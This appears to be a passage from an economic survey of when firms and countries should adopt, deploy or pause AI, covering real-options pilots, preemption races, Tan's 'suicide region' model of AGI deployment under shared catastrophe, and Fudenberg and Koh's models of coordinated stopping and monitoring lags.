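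If adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn by doing is a reason for confident planners to adopt less and cautious planners to adopt more. A planner who puts the risk at 20 percent would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn, but should instead go to only 69 percent of full adoption and see what happens. One who puts the risk at 28 percent would otherwise stay out, but should go to 42 percent.

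Gans has a good point about harms that depend on how people behave. Laboratory tests can show whether a model gives wrong answers, but they can't easily show whether students will stop working once they have the model, or whether personal tutoring will make up for that. Gans is mostly concerned with familiar harms like these, including lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks. People can notice such harms while they are still limited and respond.

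The reply is much weaker for a shared catastrophe, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself, and learning by doing is useful only if somebody can still act on the lesson. The reply also concerns how widely people use AI, not how soon companies build stronger models. Someone could accept all of it and still favor releasing today's models widely while delaying the next ones.

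The amount of use needed to reveal a harm also matters. Gans assumes that half of full adoption gives half the chance of finding a harm. If a release to 1 percent of users would reveal most of what a full release would, the planner could learn that much at far less risk. Society can also learn by doing and by waiting at the same time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) derive a speed limit for a firm that does both, and the limit adapts to what the firm learns, according to Li Gan.

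### When a pilot beats waiting

A business can learn from using AI without committing fully by running a small pilot. Tewari models when such a pilot is worth its cost. A business that deploys fully today pays the whole cost, starts earning and learns from running the system, but the system captures only part of any later improvement in AI. A business that runs a pilot pays a small sum and builds skills but earns nothing yet. A business that waits pays nothing and builds no skills. A year after piloting or waiting, the business sees how good AI has become and deploys only if that is profitable.

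In the numerical example, the quality of AI is 1 today. A pilot costs 0.12 and raises the business's skill from 0.8 to 1.2. Full deployment costs 2 and raises it from 0.8 to 1.0. The best choice depends on how good AI is likely to be next year and how much of the improvement a system installed today would capture.

| Expected quality next year | Share of improvement captured | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
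|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 80% | **0.054** | −0.103 | 0.000 |
| 1.8 | 20% | −0.098 | **0.117** | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 80% | **0.358** | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 20% | 0.016 | **0.726** | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 90% | **0.947** | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can make full deployment less attractive compared with a pilot. When the installed system captures 20 percent of improvements, raising the expected quality from 1.8 to 2.4 adds about 0.11 to the value of full deployment and 0.61 to the value of the pilot. A business that can easily swap in new models risks much less by deploying early.

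The pilot does well partly because the skills it builds are so valuable. With an expected quality of 1.8, they are worth about 0.22, nearly twice what the pilot costs. A pilot that produced only an impressive demonstration would be worth less than waiting. Tewari also assumes that the business knows beforehand how much it will learn, can pay for any of the three choices and has no rivals who respond to it. The numbers are illustrations, not estimates from real businesses. Tewari works for an AI investment firm and discloses that the firm may hold investments affected by the paper's themes.

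The model fits AI developers less well because progress depends largely on their own spending. If they all ran pilots and waited for better AI models, those models would arrive later. The model's treatment of captured improvements applies better, since a data center built today can run next year's software but will still have this year's chips.

### Whether falling costs reward waiting

The price of AI is falling so fast that waiting looks like an easy way to save money. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year. The rate depends on the test, and the paper also cites earlier estimates of about 3-fold for one mathematics test and about 24-fold for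 another.

McDonald and Siegel also cover the case in which a project's cost changes over time. The company should then decide when to invest based on the ratio of value to cost. Suppose an AI system costs 100 today and would be worth 100 to a company whenever the company set it up. If the cost falls 13-fold a year and the interest rate is 5 percent, the company should wait until the value is about 52 times the cost. This takes only about a year and a half, by which time the system costs less than 2. Starting today would gain the company nothing, while this plan is worth about 91.

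The business should wait less if the value is falling too. If the value halves every year, the best wait is only about eight months. If the value falls 13-fold a year, as the cost does, the ratio of value to cost never improves and there is no reason to wait.

A developer that sells a fixed level of capability is close to this last case, because its customers' savings are revenue it loses. Epoch AI reported in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. It concluded that a company would struggle to keep an advantage without improving its models. A developer that waited a year to build today's best model cheaply would be selling something many of its customers could run on their own computers.

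The estimates also measure the cost of getting answers from a model, not the cost of training the next one. Frontier developers have spent more even as answers have become cheaper, because they keep aiming for more capable models. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

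A company that waits saves money largely because others have already paid for the research, so the saving would shrink if everyone waited. Waiting is worth most to a business that uses AI for other work, such as handling insurance claims, because that work doesn't lose value just because AI gets cheaper. It is worth least to a company whose customers pay extra for the best model available, since that company would no longer be offering the best model.

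## The case that rivals destroy the value of waiting

Waiting for better information helps a company only if the opportunity is still there afterward. An AI company that waits may learn that the market is large after a rival has already taken it. To avoid this, the company may invest before its rivals do, which is called preemption. If the threat from rivals is strong enough, the company has little choice but to invest under uncertainty, and it may do so even when it fears that the technology could cause a disaster.

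### How likely the rival is to move, and how much it takes

In the base example, where a project that costs 100 will be worth either 180 or 60, committing today is worth 20 and waiting a year is worth 40. Suppose a rival has a probability q of capturing the project's entire value during that year. Waiting is then worth 40 × (1 − q), which exceeds 20 only if q is below one half. A company that thinks this will probably happen should commit now, despite a 50% chance of paying 100 for something worth 60.

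The rival makes waiting less valuable, but more uncertainty about the project still favors waiting. If the possible values are 220 and 20, waiting is worth 60 × (1 − q), and the company should wait unless q is above two-thirds.

The value of waiting also depends on how much the rival would take. Suppose committing today would keep the rival out, but if the company waits, the rival is certain to move first and take a fifth of the project's value. After a year, the project will be worth 144 or 48 to the company, so waiting is worth 22, still slightly more than committing. If the rival takes half, the project will be worth 90 or 30. Neither covers the cost of 100, so the company wouldn't invest, and waiting is worth nothing, just as if the rival had taken the whole project.

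The rival chooses when to move, so q depends partly on what the rival expects the company to do. If both face the same costs and prospects, each should commit if it thinks the other probably will. Both can therefore commit even if both would rather wait.

### How far rivals bring each other forward

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modelled two firms that can watch each other but cannot commit to an adoption date. Suppose a firm would gain most by adopting first in year five, and that the leader would then do better than the follower. The other firm would want to adopt just before year five. Anticipating this, the first firm would want to adopt slightly earlier still. The adoption date keeps getting earlier until leading is worth no more than following.

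Economists call this result rent equalization. *Innovation in a generalized timing game* (Smirnov and Wait, 2013) explains that the first firm enters much earlier than a monopolist would, which uses up everything it could have gained from being first. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that the result doesn't hold in general for more than two firms, and that two firms may both adopt late if the gain from preempting is small enough.

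Their firms face no uncertainty about the market. *Strategic Investment under Uncertainty* (Huisman, Kort and colleagues, 2004) describes a race in which demand changes at random. In its numerical example, two firms can each enter a new market at a cost of 100. If demand is Y, a firm alone in the market earns 0.75Y a year, and two firms earn 0.5Y each. Demand grows by 1.5 percent a year on average, its volatility is 10 percent and the interest rate is 5 percent. These numbers give the following entry points.

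| Level of demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | Entering first would break even |
| 6.3 | The first of two rivals enters |
| 8.2 | A firm with no rivals would enter |
| 12.3 | The second of two rivals enters |

The race lowers the level of demand at which the first firm invests from 8.2 to 6.3, which is still above the break-even point. The first firm has some reason to wait because following is also worth something. When demand reaches 6.3, leading and following are each worth about 16. Together, the two rivals have about 32, less than the roughly 41 that the option would be worth to a firm with no rivals.

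The outcome can be worse if demand is already high when the race begins. At a demand level of 8, leading is worth 39 and following is worth 28, but if both firms enter at once each gets only 14. If they can't agree on who goes first, each does best to leave its entry to chance, and Huisman and colleagues find that they enter together a little under 30 percent of the time. On average each gets only 28, the same as from following. At demand levels between 6.3 and 7, entering together would lose money. AI companies could make this mistake if each builds data centers for demand that is only large enough for one.

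### Whether uncertainty speeds up the race

The solo rule from *The Value of Waiting to Invest* lets the trigger for investing rise without limit as uncertainty grows. Mason and Weeds (2009), in *Investment, Uncertainty and Pre-emption*, show that a rival puts a ceiling on it. As a multiple of the level at which the NPV test would approve the investment, the ceiling is

1 / (a − b)

Here a is the share of its solo earnings that the leader keeps after the follower enters, and b is the share that the follower earns. If the leader keeps 75 percent and the follower earns 50 percent, the ceiling is 4. If the follower earns only 10 percent, the ceiling is about 1.5, and the leader invests at nearly the same point as under the NPV test.

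The trigger can be far below its ceiling at ordinary levels of uncertainty. Suppose that once both firms have entered, the leader earns 75 percent and the follower 50 percent of what a firm would earn alone. Rivalry then lowers the trigger for a $10 billion data center from $18.6 billion to about $11.4 billion at 20 percent volatility, and from $33 billion to about $14.5 billion at 40 percent. The lower figures value the data center as if the leader would never have a competitor, so its actual value is somewhat less. Uncertainty still delays investment in this example, but much less than it would without a rival.

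Greater uncertainty can make the first firm invest sooner, though only in unusual conditions. The leader in a race invests when leading and following are worth the same, rather than at the time that would otherwise be best for it. Uncertainty therefore brings investment forward if it adds more to the value of leading than to the value of following. Mason and Weeds explain in an earlier draft, *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* (2005), that this can happen when the second firm's entry raises the leader's earnings. The leader then benefits from that entry without paying for it, while the follower pays the full cost of entering.

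The effect is small. In one case that Mason and Weeds plot, where the second firm's entry adds 20 percent to the leader's earnings, uncertainty lowers the leader's trigger by at most about half a percent. A rival could help an AI company in this way by getting businesses used to AI or encouraging suppliers to build more chip factories, but it also takes customers and pushes down prices. The model is good evidence that rivals reduce the value of waiting, but only weak evidence that uncertainty itself makes firms invest sooner.

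How much rivalry reduces the value of waiting varies a lot. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, values two chances to pursue the same patent, each requiring an investment of 100, at the point where the NPV is zero. A single firm holding both would have an option worth 40. Two competing firms would have options worth a total of 12 if the hazard rate of discovery is 10 percent a year, 5 if it is 20 percent and 1 if it is 50 percent. Letting a rival start first is more dangerous when a firm can expect to make the discovery sooner.

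These figures use a volatility of 25 percent. When Weeds raises it to 35 percent, with a hazard rate of 10 percent, both firms hold back and keep 47 of the 51 that a single owner would have. *Effects of Strategic Interactions on the Option Value of Waiting* also finds a case in which firms preempt each other when uncertainty is low but do better by investing together when it is high. Weeds expects preemption mainly where the leader's advantage lasts and the follower is slow to respond. A company gains less from moving first if a rival can start its own project as soon as it sees the company move.

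### A disaster that both sides share

The loser of the race in these models misses a chance to make money, but a company that loses an AI race might also suffer from the winner's mistakes. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each can improve its chances by taking fewer precautions. In one case, every team thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, and skimping on safety can help a team as much as skill can. If the teams know nothing about anyone's abilities, including their own, the risk of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. With two teams, the risk rises to two-thirds if each learns how capable it is. The model doesn't include timing, so teams have no option to wait.

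Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, a paper revised in May 2026, adds a shared catastrophe to a race over when to deploy AGI. The two players are countries, meant to represent the United States and China, though Tan also cites the behavior of companies. AGI is worth V if it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended, and the probability of this is π. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player D. Deploying costs I. The player that deploys first, the leader, gets most of the value and the follower gets a share S. Their expected payoffs are:

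Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines. The follower avoids the cost of deploying, but it can't avoid the damage. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore removes D, and leading is better than following whenever

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It is the same whether a catastrophe would cause a recession or kill everyone. The leader's own expected payoff is positive only at a higher value of V:

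V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

For example, suppose deployment costs 10, the probability of alignment is 0.8, the follower gets nothing and each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe. The preemption threshold is 12.5 and the break-even threshold is 62.5. If the value of AGI is between these thresholds, a player that expects its rival to deploy will want to deploy first, even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If each player would lose 400 instead, the break-even threshold rises to 112.5 while the preemption threshold stays at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

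A planner who added up both players' gains and losses would count the loss from a catastrophe twice, once for each player. If each player would lose 200, the planner would wait until AGI was worth 112.5, and that threshold still excludes harm to everyone outside the two countries. Even a player that deployed only when it expected to gain would therefore deploy too early.

Safety work narrows the range in which a player deploys at an expected loss. In Tan's model, the probability of alignment rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If it reached 0.99, the preemption threshold would be 10.1 and the break-even threshold 12.1, leaving almost no such range. But the preemption threshold would also fall, because better safety makes the prize more attractive to both players. They may therefore race harder, though each deployment would do less expected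 damage.

### Developers who think they are safer

Many people who build frontier AI say that they take its dangers seriously. Tan argues that this can be a reason to go faster. If a player thinks the probability of alignment would be higher under its own control than under its rival's, letting the rival lead makes a catastrophe more likely. With no prize for the follower, the advantage of leading becomes

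π_self × V − I + D × (π_self − π_rival)

Tan calls the last term the "saviour premium". Unlike the shared loss, it doesn't cancel, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. Suppose a developer puts its own probability of alignment at 0.80 and its rival's at 0.75. With D at 200, the premium is 10, enough to cover the cost of deploying. The preemption threshold falls to zero, so the developer would rather lead than follow even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

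Tan reads public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples of this motive. It is hard to tell from such statements how much the motive affects what these leaders do, since a company that wanted to lead for commercial reasons could say the same things. Two rivals can also each believe that they are five points safer than the other, in which case at least one is wrong but both have the extra reason to race.

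The motive also depends on what happens after the first deployment. Tan's game ends there, so the safer developer prevents the rival's deployment by going first. If the rival would deploy anyway, the world faces both risks. If the safer developer's system has a 0.80 probability of alignment, the rival's has 0.75, and the two fail independently, the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent, compared with 25 percent if only the rival had deployed. The safer developer would therefore have increased the risk unless its AGI could stop the rival's or make it safer. The argument for going first also fails if hurrying reduces the safer developer's own probability of alignment below 0.75.

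### The option to leave AGI undeployed

The preemption threshold is based on a comparison between leading and following, which leaves out the case where nobody deploys. Suppose AGI is worth 30 in Tan's example, with the other numbers as before and both players equally safe. The leader's expected payoff is −26 and the follower's is −40, but both get 0 if neither deploys. A player should go first if it expects its rival to deploy, and wait if it expects its rival to wait. Joint waiting is as stable as racing if each player trusts the other to keep waiting.

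If the player isn't sure whether its rival will deploy, it can compare a certain −26 from deploying with a chance of −40 from waiting. It should deploy only if it thinks there is more than a 65 percent chance that the rival will deploy if it waits, a cutoff like the one-half in the base example. Several rivals can push a player past this cutoff even if each is fairly unlikely to deploy. If five rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of deploying, the chance that at least one does is 67 percent.

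Once waiting is possible, the size of the catastrophe, D, matters again. If D is 400, leading is worth −66 and following is worth −80, so a player should deploy only if it is more than 82.5 percent sure that its rival will. If D is 1,000, the cutoff rises to 93 percent. A worse catastrophe does not change Tan's preemption threshold, but a player needs much stronger evidence that its rival will deploy before racing makes sense.

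Tan contrasts the AGI race with nuclear deterrence, in which a more destructive war makes each side less willing to strike first. But Tan compares a nuclear first strike with nobody striking, and deploying AGI first with the rival deploying first. If the AGI comparison were also with nobody acting, its threshold would be the ordinary break-even one. With no prize for the follower, the formula for that threshold is identical to Tan's nuclear formula, so it also rises with D. The contrast therefore depends on assuming that if one side holds back, the other won't.

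Even the payoff of 0 for joint waiting is probably too low, because safety research could continue in the meantime. Suppose both players waited until the probability of alignment was 0.99, and AGI was still worth 30. The leader would then expect 17.7 and the follower −2. If each had an equal chance of leading, waiting would be worth about 8 to each, before discounting for the delay. The model leaves out this gain, which is a large part of the option value of waiting.

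Tan acknowledges that the paper does not price this option. Volatility appears in the paper's equation for the value of AGI but not in either threshold, because both thresholds compare payoffs at the moment of deployment. The model therefore can't show whether greater uncertainty would make the players deploy earlier or later. It supports the narrower claim that a shared catastrophe gives a player no reason to hold back once it is sure that its rival will deploy.

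### Whether a small disaster would slow the race

Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race by itself, although many people expect such a "warning shot" to make developers more careful, much as the Chernobyl accident changed attitudes to nuclear power. Tan's examples include a market crash caused by trading software and a power grid program that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such an event might convince both players that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but D still cancels. A player that thinks itself safer would have a larger premium and more reason to hurry. Tan makes an exception for a disaster so severe that governments make the deployer pay for unsafe systems or share the prize.

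The prediction is doubtful even on Tan's own terms, because a disaster could also change what the players believe about alignment. If they lowered their probability of alignment from 0.8 to 0.6, the preemption threshold would rise from 12.5 to 16.7. The increase is modest, but some players that had been about to deploy would now wait.

The effect is larger for a player that is unsure about its rival. With AGI worth 30 and D at 200, the fall from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise the cutoff for deploying from 65 percent to 90 percent. A player that thinks itself five points safer than its rival, at 0.80 against 0.75, has a lower cutoff of 52 percent. If a disaster convinced it that D was 400, not 200, its cutoff would rise to 66 percent. The premium makes it more eager to beat a rival that is certain to deploy, but the larger loss from deploying matters more when the rival might wait.

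A warning shot could therefore make some developers race and others stop. Tan's prediction is most convincing if the disaster leaves each developer sure its rivals will continue, and much less so if all of them see the same event and each has reason to think the others are frightened too.

### How much the second developer would get

Tan assumes that the follower gets almost nothing, because the first AGI would quickly improve itself and give its owner an overwhelming lead in research and military power. The case for deploying first weakens as the follower's share grows. With AGI worth 30, a player that expects no share as the follower should deploy if it is at least 65 percent sure that its rival will. If it expects 20 percent of the value, the cutoff rises to 87.5 percent. If it expects 30 percent, it would rather follow than lead, so it has no reason to deploy first even if its rival is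 certain to deploy. When the follower's share is above about 44 percent, Tan's suicide region disappears.

The market for today's models doesn't look winner-take-all. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models close to the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, which also suggests that followers can catch up. A company that releases its next model a few months after a rival may lose sales and have to charge less, but it will still have customers.

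Close competition also makes waiting riskier. A company with a two-year lead can wait six months without much fear of losing it, while a company with a two-month lead can't. When developers are close together, the second one probably keeps more of the prize, but each is also more likely to find that a rival has moved while it was waiting. In the base example, the amount the rival takes falls while q rises. Which effect matters more will depend on the product, so a short gap between models isn't enough to tell.

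The gap is also a poor guide to AGI if a small lead could suddenly become permanent. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that a firm with a tiny head start can sometimes drive its rivals out of a patent race, depending on whether a firm that has fallen behind can leapfrog the leader. If the first AGI improved itself so fast that nobody could overtake it, a lead of a few weeks might be enough, and Tan's assumption would be close to the truth. If rivals could copy the method or find a better one, the follower might still get a substantial share.

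Tan's assumption is also more plausible for some players than others. A country might fear that a rival's AGI would threaten its independence, and no later product could make up for that loss. A company that finishes second can still sell to customers who want a cheaper model or a different supplier, unless the winner's technology makes everyone else's useless. That outcome is unlikely when a company is only deciding whether to delay its next ordinary model by a few months, so the threat from rivals removes only part of the value of waiting.

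## The case that rivals can wait together

Having a rival can also be a reason to wait. If pushing ahead would start a race that leaves everyone worse off, a company may do best to hold back as long as its rivals do. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, quote two AI executives who took this position at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Economists have found conditions under which firms would hold back even without one.

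### Two firms afraid to start a patent race

In Weeds's model, two firms compete for one patent, and each chooses when to start its research. A firm that starts early may win a patent worth little, but if it waits, its rival may win the patent first.

The firms may end up racing, in which case one starts early and the other follows later. They may also both wait for longer than a firm with no rival would, and then start at the same moment. For example, suppose a project costs 100, the hazard rate of discovery is 10 percent a year, the interest rate is 5 percent and the patent's value has no tendency to grow. The model then gives these patent values at which firms start:

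| | Volatility 20% | Volatility 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with no rival | 280 | 640 |
| First firm in a race | 167 | 253 |
| Second firm in a race | 359 | 605 |
| Both firms, after waiting together | not stable | 1,066 |

The firms can wait together because if one starts, the other soon follows. Once the leader has started, it could make the discovery any day, so its rival's option to wait loses value. At 50 percent volatility, the rival then starts when the patent is worth 605, not 1,066. The leader therefore gets only a short head start, and it gives up the chance to see whether the patent becomes more valuable. Weeds compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until somebody breaks away near the end.

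Waiting together is stable only if starting alone is never worth more than waiting, at any value the patent reaches while the firms wait. At 50 percent volatility, when the patent is worth 450, starting alone is worth 103 and waiting is worth 106. At 20 percent volatility, when the patent is worth 280, starting alone is worth 44 and waiting is worth 29, so one firm would start alone. Weeds finds that joint waiting is more likely when the patent's value is more volatile, discovery is slower or the interest rate is higher. If discovery is almost immediate, the option to wait disappears and the first firm starts as soon as it would break even.

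Even at 50 percent volatility, the firms will race if each expects the other to. When the patent is worth 253, the opportunity is worth 50 to each firm if they wait together and 32 if they race. Weeds calls racing out of fear "somewhat irrational" and assumes that the firms will settle on the outcome that is better for both, which is optimistic for companies that distrust each other.

Joint waiting isn't ideal either. A single owner of both projects would start one when the patent was worth 694 and the other when it was worth 1,815. The two rivals start later than this owner would, and both start at once. If AI companies behaved this way, a quiet period could end in a sudden rush, which might leave little time for safety work when it was most needed.

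### How far a shared danger lets the frontier go

Whereas firms in a patent race wait because the prize may grow, the two firms in *Racing to Ruin* stop because further development could cause a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm improves its technology at a steady speed until it stops for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a hazard rate of disaster that depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

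A firm that develops for a moment longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing all of them. It should therefore continue as long as those profits grow faster than the hazard rate.

In one example, the two firms compete for shares of a prize. A firm with technology x, whose rival has technology y, earns a profit proportional to

e^(βx) × e^(γx) / (e^(γx) + e^(γy))

The first part is the prize, which grows with the firm's own technology at rate β. The rest is the firm's share, and γ measures how strongly a lead increases it. Suppose β is 0.3, γ is 1 and the hazard rate is 0.2e^(0.4x) for the firm in front. When the firms are level, advancing raises a firm's profits at a rate of β + γ/2, or 0.8, with 0.3 coming from a larger prize and 0.5 from taking part of the rival's share.

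The hazard rate starts at 0.2 and reaches 0.8 when x is about 3.5. Neither firm will pass this ceiling if each can see immediately when the other stops. If one firm stops there, the other stops too, because it can gain at most 0.8 by going on and the hazard rate is already 0.8. Each firm knows the other will copy it, so stopping is safe. The same reasoning works for more than two firms.

There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, which is about 1.9 in this example. The last firm to stop always has a rival at or beyond the starting point, so it has at least as much reason to continue.

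Without rivalry, γ would be zero and the firms would stop at about 1.0. The chance that a disaster happens before they stop follows from the hazard rate:

| Stopping point | Technology | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| No rivalry | 1.0 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.9 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 78% |

Firms that could bind themselves to a common stopping point would also choose 1.0. If they advance together, their shares don't change, so each gains only the 0.3 from a larger prize. But they can't stay there without a binding agreement. If one stopped at 1.0, the other could gain about 0.8 by moving ahead, against a hazard rate of only 0.3. Fudenberg and Koh find that if one firm is expected to stop first, both continue to the ceiling in this example. They stop at different points, both below the ceiling, only when γ is above about 1.8.

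These firms stop sooner when the technology is more dangerous. If the hazard rate started at 0.4 instead of 0.2, the ceiling would fall to 1.7, and the chance of disaster by that point would fall to 63 percent. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe doesn't change the preemption threshold, because a player compares going first with letting its rival go first, whereas in the present model a firm that stops can make its rival stop too. But the firms count only their own lost profits, so even a stopping point of 1.0 could be much too late for everyone else.

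### When rivals are slow to find out

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. With a detection lag, a firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the danger remains until the rival finds out. If the lag is long enough, neither firm gains by stopping first, and both may race forever, in which case a disaster is certain.

Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long the lag has to be in a case where the firms have already passed the point at which they would both like to stop. Suppose the hazard rate is 1 a year, so racing leads to disaster after one year on average. A firm's own progress raises its profits by 50 percent a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25 percent and the interest rate is 10 percent. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, only if the average lag is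 longer than

(λ − α + β) / (rα) = (1 − 0.5 + 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years

In this formula, λ is the hazard rate, r is the interest rate, and α and β are the effects of the firm's own progress and its rival's. Fifteen years is far longer than any plausible lag between AI companies. Stopping is worthwhile because it eventually ends the danger, and these firms care a lot about the profits they would earn afterward. A firm that discounted the future at 100 percent a year, perhaps because it might run out of money, would have a limit of only 18 months.

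With a shorter lag, the firms eventually stop, but each prefers the other to stop first. Both may therefore go some way past the ceiling before one stops. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the lag is short, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to it. Slow detection is thus a modest problem in this model, provided each firm is sure that its rival would stop once it heard.

### How much trust the firms need

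Suppose instead that each firm thinks its rival may be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. With the numbers above and an average lag of two years, they are:

| Chance that the rival is willing to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Neither firm ever stops |
| 9% to 17% | Willing firms may stop together at once or race forever |
| Above 17% | Willing firms are less likely to race forever as trust rises |

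At 50 percent trust, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. The trust required is low because racing is so deadly that even a small chance of ending it is worth taking. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, both firms would race forever unless their trust were at least about 38 percent. Firms that see only a moderate danger therefore need much more trust than firms that expect a disaster soon.

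Faster detection can make stopping harder at first, then easier. Suppose each firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at about 8 percent. If news that a rival has stopped takes three years to arrive on average, both firms can stop on an agreed date, because a firm that kept racing to check on its rival would face three more years of danger. If the news takes one year, the added danger is small enough that each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof, so neither stops. If it takes six months, a firm can stop first and expect a willing rival to follow soon, so stopping becomes worthwhile again.

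With these numbers, this effect occurs only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Outside that range, faster news either helps or makes no difference, so the result is a weak argument against monitoring in general. It does suggest that a small improvement in monitoring could fail to help when two developers hardly trust each other.

### Keeping pace with safety research

A company that stops a training run can usually start another one later. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this by letting each firm race, slow down, pause or resume at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. If the firm goes above it, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, even if both firms have paused.

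The firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety. For example, suppose safety advances half as fast as development at full speed, and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. At full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 40 percent a year, and its rival's progress lowers them by 30 percent. Suppose also that the hazard rate is constant whenever the leading firm is above the threshold.

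Each firm's profits grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both keep pace with safety. When the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, the extra growth is worth the danger and the firms won't keep pace with safety for long. When the hazard rate is between 5 and 20 percent, both racing and keeping pace with safety are equilibria, because each firm will do what it expects its rival to do.

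Above 20 percent, all firms racing is no longer an equilibrium. A firm that slows to the speed of safety gives up 20 percentage points of growth from its own progress. Once the loss from the danger exceeds this, a firm at the front gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each keeps pace as long as the other does, and races forever if the other breaks away. The threat works less well when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm can race in secret during the lag and keep the lead it builds.

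With the numbers above, pacing can be sustained with a lag between internal and public models of up to about three years and four months if the hazard rate is 10 percent, but only about eight months if it is 6 percent. The lag is therefore a serious obstacle when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh note that an outside evaluator working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on internal progress.

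Two of this model's assumptions may be too optimistic. The first is that safety advances by itself without using the firms' resources. In practice, AI companies do much of the safety research and have to give it staff and computing capacity. The second is that firms start level with the safety threshold, as they do in the examples. If safety starts far enough behind, the leader races forever, because waiting for it to catch up would mean giving up too much growth, and the danger would continue in the meantime. The model is therefore less encouraging when there is already a large safety gap.

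### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) shows that whether AI competition is a prisoner's dilemma, as many people describe it, depends on the size of the shared danger. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. The paper models two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated program. The winner gets A and the loser gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. If only one accelerates, the other still wins with probability x, where x is less than one-half.

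A country that accelerates while its rival doesn't raises its chance of winning from one-half to 1 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is worth more than the added risk:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

For example, if winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and x is 0.3, the left-hand side is 16. If c is 10, each country should accelerate whatever the other does. If c is 30, each country gets 60 if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone gets only 46. But if its rival accelerates, a country loses the 30 either way, and it ends up with 30 if it accelerates too and 14 if it holds back. It should therefore hold back if it thinks its rival is less than about 47 percent likely to accelerate.

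The countries then have a coordination problem, which reassurance can solve. Reassurance alone would not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a country would gain even more by accelerating if it were sure its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race to superintelligence is a coordination problem of this kind, which they call a "trust dilemma". They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing toward it also makes war and loss of control more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that racing may make sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own choices affect whether its opponent races.

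Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose whether to accelerate, until one of them develops AGI. Each can threaten to accelerate forever if the other does so once. This threat is most effective when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime. If both sides think AGI is close, there may be little time to punish a country that breaks away. The threat also works only if each side can detect what the other is doing. Cooperation becomes harder as AGI gets nearer, unless the feared harm rises enough to offset this. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends a later set of models to include risks that build up over time, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

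### When waiting teaches something

In the models discussed so far, the players already know how dangerous the technology is, and they don't learn to handle it better by waiting. In their September paper, Fudenberg and Koh mention an earlier exception, a preliminary draft called *Safety Not Guaranteed*. In it, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) modelled two countries that can use a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better.

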